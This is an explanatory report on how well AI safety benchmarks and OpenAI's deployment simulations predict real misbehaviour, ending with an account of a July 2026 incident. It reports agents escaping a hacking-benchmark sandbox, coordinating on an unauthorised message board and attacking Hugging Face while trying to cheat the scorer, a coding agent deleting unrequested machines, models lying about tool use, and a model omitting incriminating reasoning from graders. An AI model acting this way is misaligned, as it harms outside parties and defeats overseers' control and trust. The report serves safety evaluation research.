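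R-Judge's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks depends on how one scores the test. Among the 18 models, the correlation was +0.41 when the score was the share of harmless records recognized, and −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records found. Neither was statistically significant, but a researcher who tried only one scoring method could have confidently concluded that higher R-Judge scores predict safer behavior, or the opposite, depending on the method.

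None of the three outcomes is a record of real harm. The blackmail scenarios are made up, and the customers in the ordinary tasks are simulated. A strong correlation would therefore have shown only that one test predicts another, which is a necessary step towards predicting harm in real use but not enough on its own.

### A comparison of newer models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran a similar comparison on twelve newer models. They used AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules to meet a performance target. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. Kendall's W is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings without ties. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench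 but the safest on AgentDojo.

This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because ten of the twelve models resisted every InjecAgent attack, so that benchmark contributed almost nothing to the comparison. The AgentDojo results are also strange. Every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no InjecAgent attack did, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues think these models are so capable that they follow all instructions, including hidden ones.

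Another possible explanation is that the AgentDojo scale is reversed. The researchers calculated the rate of successful attacks as one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the safest models would appear to be the least safe. With the scale corrected, Grok 4.20 would be the least safe on all four benchmarks among the eleven models with complete results, and W, recalculated from the published scores, would be about 0.45. Llama 4 Maverick fits this explanation badly, because it would then have resisted 92% of AgentDojo's attacks even though 42% of InjecAgent's succeeded against it. Until someone reads the transcripts, which is necessary to settle the question, the study by Wang and colleagues is better evidence that the benchmarks rank models differently.

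### General ability as a hidden ingredient

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with tests of general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores correlated highly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. General ability plays much the same role here as age did when researchers used the stroke score to predict death.

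In the newer data, the effect varies with the harm and the scoring rule. In the study by Wang and colleagues, general knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. A benchmark that mostly measured general ability might therefore rank models in the wrong order for those harms. However, the negative correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers went from 21 models to 40, so it may not hold for models in general. On R-Judge, exam-style knowledge correlated at +0.76 with the official F1 score but at only +0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless.

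### Saturated tests and averages

Many people read HELM Safety, a set of five datasets from Stanford, as a measure of how safe a model is because it reports one average over all five. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models on the four datasets that plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Three of the four were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. On a dataset of 100 prompts, a model with a true pass rate of 93% will often score from 88% to 98% by chance, so such a test can hardly separate most of these models, though it could still catch a much weaker one.

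On the fourth dataset, HarmBench, the average pass rate was 67%. HarmBench therefore accounts for most of the differences in refusal between models, but it makes up only a fifth of the overall average, so a model that scores 20 points higher on HarmBench gains 4 points overall.

Stewart and colleagues then asked whether one underlying attribute, a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain the HarmBench results. HarmBench has three types of item. Standard items are direct requests, contextual items place the request in a longer scenario, and copyright items ask for protected text. The method works as follows:

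1. Make a table with a row for each of the 81 models and a column for each of 398 items, and mark whether the model passed.
2. Hide a random fifth of the cells.
3. Fit two formulas to the remaining cells. Both describe how difficult each item is. One gives each model a single number for its tendency to refuse, and the other gives it three numbers, one for each type of item.
4. Predict the hidden cells with both formulas, see which does better, and repeat with four more random splits.

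The researchers compared the predictions by log-loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a formula gave to the true result in each hidden cell. A lower log-loss is better. The best formula with one number per model had a log-loss of 0.322, and the formula with three numbers had 0.258. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 72% and 77% for the true result. The formula with three numbers did better in all five splits, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

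A forecast that gave every cell the average pass rate of 67% would have a log-loss of about 0.63, so item difficulty and a single number per model already explain a good deal. Using separate numbers adds a smaller but consistent improvement. Much of that improvement comes from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with recognizing a dangerous request. When Stewart and colleagues left these items out, two numbers per model still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

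Different strengths can therefore produce the same HarmBench score:

| | Standard (199 items) | Contextual (99 items) | Copyright (100 items) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 90% | 73% |

In this invented example, Model B has a slightly better score but is three times as likely as Model A to comply with a direct harmful request. A company worried about weapons advice should therefore choose A, although B is the better choice for a publisher worried about its books.

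Averages can also create misleading differences between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse, 13 items were significantly easier for one company's models than for the other's. When the researchers matched models separately on each type of item, only one item still showed a significant difference. This doesn't rule out real differences between the companies, because the matching may have hidden some of them.

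The audit covers the models on HELM's list in June 2026, and two AI judges graded the answers, so the structure might differ with other models or judges. A score that mixes several attributes can still be useful for prediction, as the stroke score is. But anyone using a mixed score to predict a new harm should find out which part of the score predicts it. If the new harm resembles the standard items, the copyright items mostly add noise.

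### What a grade leaves out

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that version 1.0 of their benchmark, AILuminate, leaves out long conversations, bias and attacks by experts, and that its prompts and rules follow American norms. The models that label the answers also make errors, mostly by calling safe answers unsafe, and the resulting margin of error can span more than one grade. These errors partly cancel out because they also affect the reference models.

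The lack of expert attackers may matter most. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used an automated search to improve jailbreak prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one model were often less effective on another. A grade from a fixed list of prompts therefore poorly predicts how a model will respond to someone who keeps trying to jailbreak it.

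MLCommons wants results read only as measurements of particular hazards and uses, but it also provides a single overall grade to help people without technical training answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" That decision depends on every harm the system could do, including those outside the twelve hazards it measures. The makers of an earlier version had listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) started from that list and scores benchmarks on how well they guard against such problems.

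Most AI safety benchmarks have narrow coverage. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only known risks with prompts or triggers chosen in advance. Only 34% explicitly state which risks they cover. In 79%, the main result is a simple pass/fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm, so a rude remark and instructions for a weapon could count the same on the rest.

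Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of harmful request by how common that type is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 0.14% concerned hate. Multiplying these rates gives roughly 1 unrefused request about self-harm and 7 about hate per 100,000 requests. Estimated exposure is therefore about six times higher for hate, although the test failure rate is only about twice as high. This is a sensible use of base rates, but it assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as test prompts, and it doesn't account for how much damage each answer does. It also improves forecasts only for harms the benchmark already covers.

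### Narrow tests for narrow claims

One reply to all these audits is that the benchmarks' developers never claimed they would predict each other. A blood pressure reading and an eye test rank patients differently, and nobody concludes that either is invalid. Wang and colleagues say they expected the benchmarks to disagree, and that the disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. A company that builds an email assistant has good reason to care about prompt injection, and a low score on a sound injection test is enough to reject a model for that job, whatever its other scores. Stewart and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the different behaviours in HarmBench separate.

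This is a convincing defence of the tests, and it follows Kane's view that a test is valid only for particular uses. It doesn't justify buyers treating one score as a general safety rating, or developers advertising it as one. Some of the tests also fall short of their own narrow claims, as R-Judge does when scored by F1.

Even a narrow claim needs care, because results can depend heavily on details of the test. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming, where an agent secretly works against the people in charge of it, from 59% to 3%. Of the 40 agent benchmarks they surveyed, 34 run in simplified, closed environments and only one runs in a live environment. They also found no validation of benchmark results against records of real incidents.

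Researchers need many models to measure how well one safety score predicts another harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, they need about 85 models, and for a correlation of 0.13 they need about 460. The real numbers are higher because models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they aren't independent cases. Researchers can get more data from each model by comparing responses to individual requests. Gupta and colleagues paired each chat request with the same request given to an agent, which gave them 384 cases for every model. That was enough to show that a model is less likely to act unsafely on a request it refused in chat, and to estimate how much less likely.

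## Predicting a model's failures from simulated use

A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave by giving it conversations that people have had with the previous model. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Many of its standard safety tests use prompts that earlier models handled badly, so a 10% failure rate on one of them is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. A simulation with typical conversations forecasts the rate in ordinary use, and OpenAI can check that forecast after release. Deployment simulation is one of the few AI safety tests whose forecasts anyone has compared with a model's later behaviour.

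### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they developed at OpenAI:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
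4. Have another AI model grade every reply for each listed kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts don't cover them.

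Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, which could change how it behaves. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test or real use, it labelled 99–100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

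The open search in step 3 could catch a fault that doesn't have a category yet, as was true of the flattery in April 2025. The evidence for this is one case, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues later found the behaviour by running the open search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so the method would have caught it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and a rarer fault would be harder to find.

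### How close the forecasts came

The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 bad replies in 100,000 might have had a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others. Anyone who knows that ChatGPT makes up facts much more often than it praises extremists could get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model.

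A fairer test is whether the simulation beats simpler forecasts, such as those based on OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. The two could be compared in 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the scores couldn't predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

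The other simple forecast is that nothing will change. Here are six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
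| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, which no forecast based on the previous model's rate could have done. But it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. It was more accurate than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse overall on the statistical score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66 for the claim that it was better). Without the made-up facts category, it would have scored better than the previous rate. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. Developers most need forecasts for these categories, but they can't know beforehand which ones they are.

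The forecast also tended to err in the more dangerous direction, underestimating how common harms would be. It was too low by more than a factor of two in five categories, and never too high by more than a factor of about 1.5.

OpenAI made only its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered them on 6 March 2026, and those forecasts were not significantly better than either simple method. The team then improved the simulation and registered the forecasts shown in the table on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team made its predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. It reports all of this, along with two errors in its figures for the simple methods, and correcting those errors improved both methods' results.

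### Simulation errors and recalibration

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release period, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the larger problem for the worst forecasts. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and has since fixed this.

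The same idea gives a simple way to recalibrate forecasts. The simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 replies per 100,000, only two thirds of the real rate of 56.0. It then forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to the real rate gives 54.4. OpenAI later measured 63.4, which is much closer to 54.4 than to 36.5. The correction doesn't always help, however. For sexual content, it would have lowered the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the real rate of 110.2.

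OpenAI now compares one simulation with another in this way. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies on mental health would fall by about 40%. It accepted the higher rate of sexual content because it was still low. It also reported that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer that keeps improving its method may therefore never build a long record of tested forecasts, unless it keeps the old version running.

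### Old public conversations as a test of drift

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the results with the models' rates in real use.

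The conversations were two to three years older than the use they were meant to predict, so this also tested how well the method works when usage drifts. The grading rules stayed fixed, but people had begun to use ChatGPT for other things. The test doesn't isolate the effect of age, because people who agree to publish their chats may also differ from other users.

The forecasts were rough but useful. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within 1.04 orders of magnitude. Suppose the forecast for some behaviour is one bad reply in 10,000, or 1,000 in ten million. An error of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) means the real number in those ten million could be as low as 100 or as high as 10,000. That is precise enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not for a company that would accept 1,000 bad replies but not 5,000.

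Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category by their WildChat rates and by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. For comparison, two rankings of five models that differ only in that the best and third-best have swapped places have a correlation of 0.6, and they disagree on the order of three of the ten possible pairs. So WildChat often shows which model is worse on a particular behaviour, but a buyer who relied on it would regularly choose wrongly. In a similar comparison of three models, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

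Predictions were less accurate with old public data. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Even recent data can go out of date quickly. In the typical category, the rate of bad replies varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although some of this weekly variation was due to OpenAI adjusting its instructions to the model.

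### Why chat was easier to predict than tool use

WildChat's predictions were much worse in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, promising to work in the background and claiming to have completed work. They report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. They don't explain how they calculated this figure, and it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few very large errors may explain it. Predictions in the six categories were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

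One likely reason is that old chats seldom require tools. Suppose a model lies about its tools in 1% of the replies in which it uses one. If it uses a tool in 20% of replies today but only 2% of replies to WildChat prompts, the real rate of lies is 0.2% and the forecast is 0.02%. The forecast is ten times too low, even though the model lies at the same rate when it uses a tool. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so they also contain few long tasks that a model could falsely claim to have finished.

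When a user asks for abusive or violent text, the conversation contains nearly everything the model's reply depends on, and such a request from 2023 probably looks much like one from 2026. When a model uses tools, its behaviour also depends on what the tools return, which the text of an old conversation can't fully supply.

In at least one exception, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, so old conversations can sometimes bring out a new fault that involves tools. All the real rates in this study came from ChatGPT, even those for agent-related categories. An agent that works for hours on a company's files differs from WildChat more than ChatGPT use does, so forecasts for it could be even worse.

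### Simulating agents at work

To forecast how a coding agent will behave, a developer has to replay long tasks in which the agent edits files, runs programs and contacts other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools when they replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original record of each task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

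To check realism, the researchers showed a third model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no such help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. In OpenAI's later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 42%.

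A convincing simulation can still give a bad forecast, so it matters more whether the forecast matches the model's later behaviour than whether the simulation is convincing. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that it would take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, more often than an older model. When employees used the new model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user told it to delete three virtual machines, and when it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code, and some unsaved work on one machine may have been lost. The match between the forecast and the monitoring results is encouraging, but some of the tasks replayed for the forecast came from an early version of GPT-5.6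 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the older model's work. OpenAI also warns that its employees use the model differently than its customers do.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks. The fall may be partly because the graders missed misbehaviour in Astra that they would have recognized in Sol. OpenAI's graders for coding tasks relied on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there.

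### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They collected each model's replies to 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. They compared the resulting ranking of models with scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic. In Petri, an auditing model plays out an invented scenario over many messages to elicit misbehaviour from the tested model, such as deception or resisting human oversight, and a separate model judges the result.

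For the 11 models in both comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.973 (95% interval roughly 0.90 to 0.99), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The two methods put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. However, Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri chart from the models' release dates.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. One is that there may be a general safety factor, so that a model which behaves well in ordinary chats also tends to behave well when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday quality, such as following instructions, admitting uncertainty and not making things up, even though its scenarios are about more serious matters. If the first is right, an easy-to-run test on everyday chats could warn of serious harm. The second would mean that Petri's overall score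 is a less direct measure of serious misbehaviour than it appears.

Either explanation has to fit with the weak agreement between agent benchmarks, where Wang and colleagues found rank correlations between −0.33 and +0.30. The two results are compatible, because each of those benchmarks covers a narrow kind of behaviour, while WildChat and Petri both give an average over many. Suppose any two behaviours have a correlation of ρ across models, and each test averages *k* different behaviours. Then

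$$\text{correlation between two averages} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}, \qquad \text{average with one new behaviour} = \frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With a ρ of 0.16, which the small benchmark studies can't rule out, this gives:

| Behaviours in each average | Correlation between two averages | Correlation of an average with one new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
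| 20 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.39 |

Two broad tests can therefore rank models almost identically even though neither predicts any particular harm well. In this example, even the broadest average could not correlate above 0.4 with a single new behaviour. So even if a general safety factor exists, nearly identical overall rankings don't show that it is strong enough to predict how likely a model is to blackmail someone.

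The everyday-quality explanation seems more likely. WildChat contains mostly short, ordinary requests, which give a model little chance to resist oversight, so its ranking must largely reflect common faults. Serious misbehaviour can also change independently of everyday quality. In *Alignment is not solved*, the January 2026 essay that contains the Petri chart, Anthropic's Jan Leike writes that targeted training reduced one such problem, which he calls agentic misalignment, to essentially zero in the company's models from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. A behaviour that has almost disappeared from these models can't explain much of the difference between them. Leike considers automated audits the best overall measure available, but also "very imperfect".

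Release date may also explain some of the agreement. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved during 2025, and two measures that both improve with each new generation will rank models similarly. Researchers could test this by comparing only models released at about the same time. They could also split Petri's score by behaviour and check whether the WildChat ranking still predicts the parts about deception and oversight.

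### Who graded the replies

OpenAI built the simulation, tested it on its own models and used its own models as graders. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have been lenient towards other OpenAI models when it judged the WildChat replies. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order (a correlation of 0.971), but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could be lenient in the same way.

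Using the same grader before and after release can hide the grader's errors. If it misses half of all bad replies, it may find 10 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 in real use, when the true rate in both is 20. The forecast then looks perfect even though it is half the true rate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but their forecasts predict how often the graders will flag a reply.

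A predicted rate of bad replies also doesn't show how many people will be harmed. The simulation replaces only one reply at a time, in a conversation the user had with the old model, so it can't show whether a new model gradually draws people into longer or more intimate conversations. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several replies in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

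No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026. Outsiders can run the WildChat version on any model they have access to, but only the developer knows the real rates needed to check the forecast. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's written reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour modestly, from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty. The most useful replication would come from another developer using its own users' conversations.

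Other companies use related methods. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use them. Running 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have revealed faults such as failed tool calls. But Nubank replaces any tool that could change something with a stand-in that returns plausible answers, so the tests don't cover the side effects of the agents' actions. Nubank uses the simulation to screen out bad versions of an agent and relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

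### Failures too rare to simulate

OpenAI estimates that its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Yet if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 80 times a week.

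Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling riskier conversations and then correcting for it. If a type of conversation makes up 0.1% of real use but 10% of the sample, each failure found in it would count one hundredth as much in the estimate. This finds more rare failures for the same amount of computing, but only if someone already knows which conversations are risky. It can't help with failures that depend on an ability no earlier model had, because no old conversation would require that ability. For such failures, OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke the worst behaviour a model can produce.

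## Capability thresholds and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

OpenAI also rates major new models against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. These ratings concern catastrophes that are too rare to show up in simulated conversations. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two models, one of which was rated High for cybersecurity. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a capability rating may not reliably predict what a model will do without being asked.

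### Which harms OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning events that kill or badly injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
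3. **Severe:** the harm would reach the scale above.
4. **Net new:** people could not cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could prevent it from following.

Three abilities met the criteria in April 2025, and each has two thresholds. A "hardened" target is a system that its owners have secured against attack.

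| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
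| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it promised to stop development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

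In an earlier version, OpenAI called its table of ratings a "Scorecard" and allowed a model to be released only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. It also promised to keep looking for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in OpenAI's work.

OpenAI put five other abilities into research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without a person directing it. The others are replicating and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, behaving differently in tests than in real use, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI moved the nuclear category there partly because nobody can fully study such weapons outside a classified setting. Even a very dangerous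 harm can therefore have no threshold because it is hard to measure.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework altogether. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and that it would deal with the rest through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The criteria may explain why persuasion has no threshold, since manipulation tends to do its damage gradually, but not why it isn't a research category, since research categories don't have to meet the criteria. Nine days after the date on the new framework, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. Keeping persuasion on the list probably wouldn't have stopped that release, because the known harms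 were far below the level the framework calls severe.

### How test results become a rating

Before rating a model, OpenAI's testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools they have, because they want to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For many tests, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a given level. OpenAI used four such tests to decide whether its GPT-5.6 models were High in biology:

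| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.5% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Practical knowledge seldom written down | 80% | 84.1% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The models passed three of the four thresholds, so as a precaution OpenAI treated them as High. It thought two of the tests might be saturated. No model reached the threshold on any of three harder tests for the Critical level.

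The cybersecurity rating relied more on judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, scored 96.7% on a set of hacking puzzles, well above the High threshold. To check for Critical ability, OpenAI had it spend several days searching widely used software for flaws. Sol found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI rated it High and wrote that in testing it was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

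This summarizes the tests accurately, but a reader could easily take it as a limit on what Sol can ever do. Irregular, a security lab that also tested Sol, reported that it solved none of the lab's nine hardest challenges. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%. OpenAI itself regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools or more computing power may reveal more.

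### The attack on Hugging Face

Sol's rating is dated 9 July 2026, after the events that led to the break-in had begun. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, contacted each other and attacked outside systems.

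Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's working systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

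An internal research model carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to Sol, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended for release. Agents running on Sol also took part. One reproduced an attack that others had developed, and two more read private data. A third model, also internal, was involved only in a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

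There appears to be no published rating of the main internal model. The tests were partly meant to measure its hacking ability, so the harm happened while OpenAI was still collecting the evidence needed to rate it.

The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the benchmark. According to Wijk and colleagues, they had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but assumed that the automated scorer would check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about that scorer. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. It also says that its version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized" before continuing.

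The independent findings are more reliable about the general pattern than about exact numbers. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

### The case for the rating as a warning

A High cybersecurity rating means that a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or find and exploit important flaws, and the agents did both. In April 2025, fifteen months before the break-in, OpenAI had warned that a model with this ability and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring. The warning described the danger well, and it gave anyone planning a test of a High-rated model reason to ask whether the sandbox would contain it.

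The rating was much less useful for judging which model or test was most dangerous. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, and it gave the two smaller GPT-5.6 models the same rating. A score that is the same for every model in a group can't rank them, so its AUC within that group is 0.5 for any outcome.

The line between High and Critical also looks less clear after July. OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments", which is close to its own description of Critical capability. This doesn't prove that Sol's rating was wrong, because another model did most of the work and the agents worked together. OpenAI rates each model individually, usually from tests where it works alone or under a planned set-up. Wijk and colleagues found that the group achieved things no agent could have achieved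 by itself.

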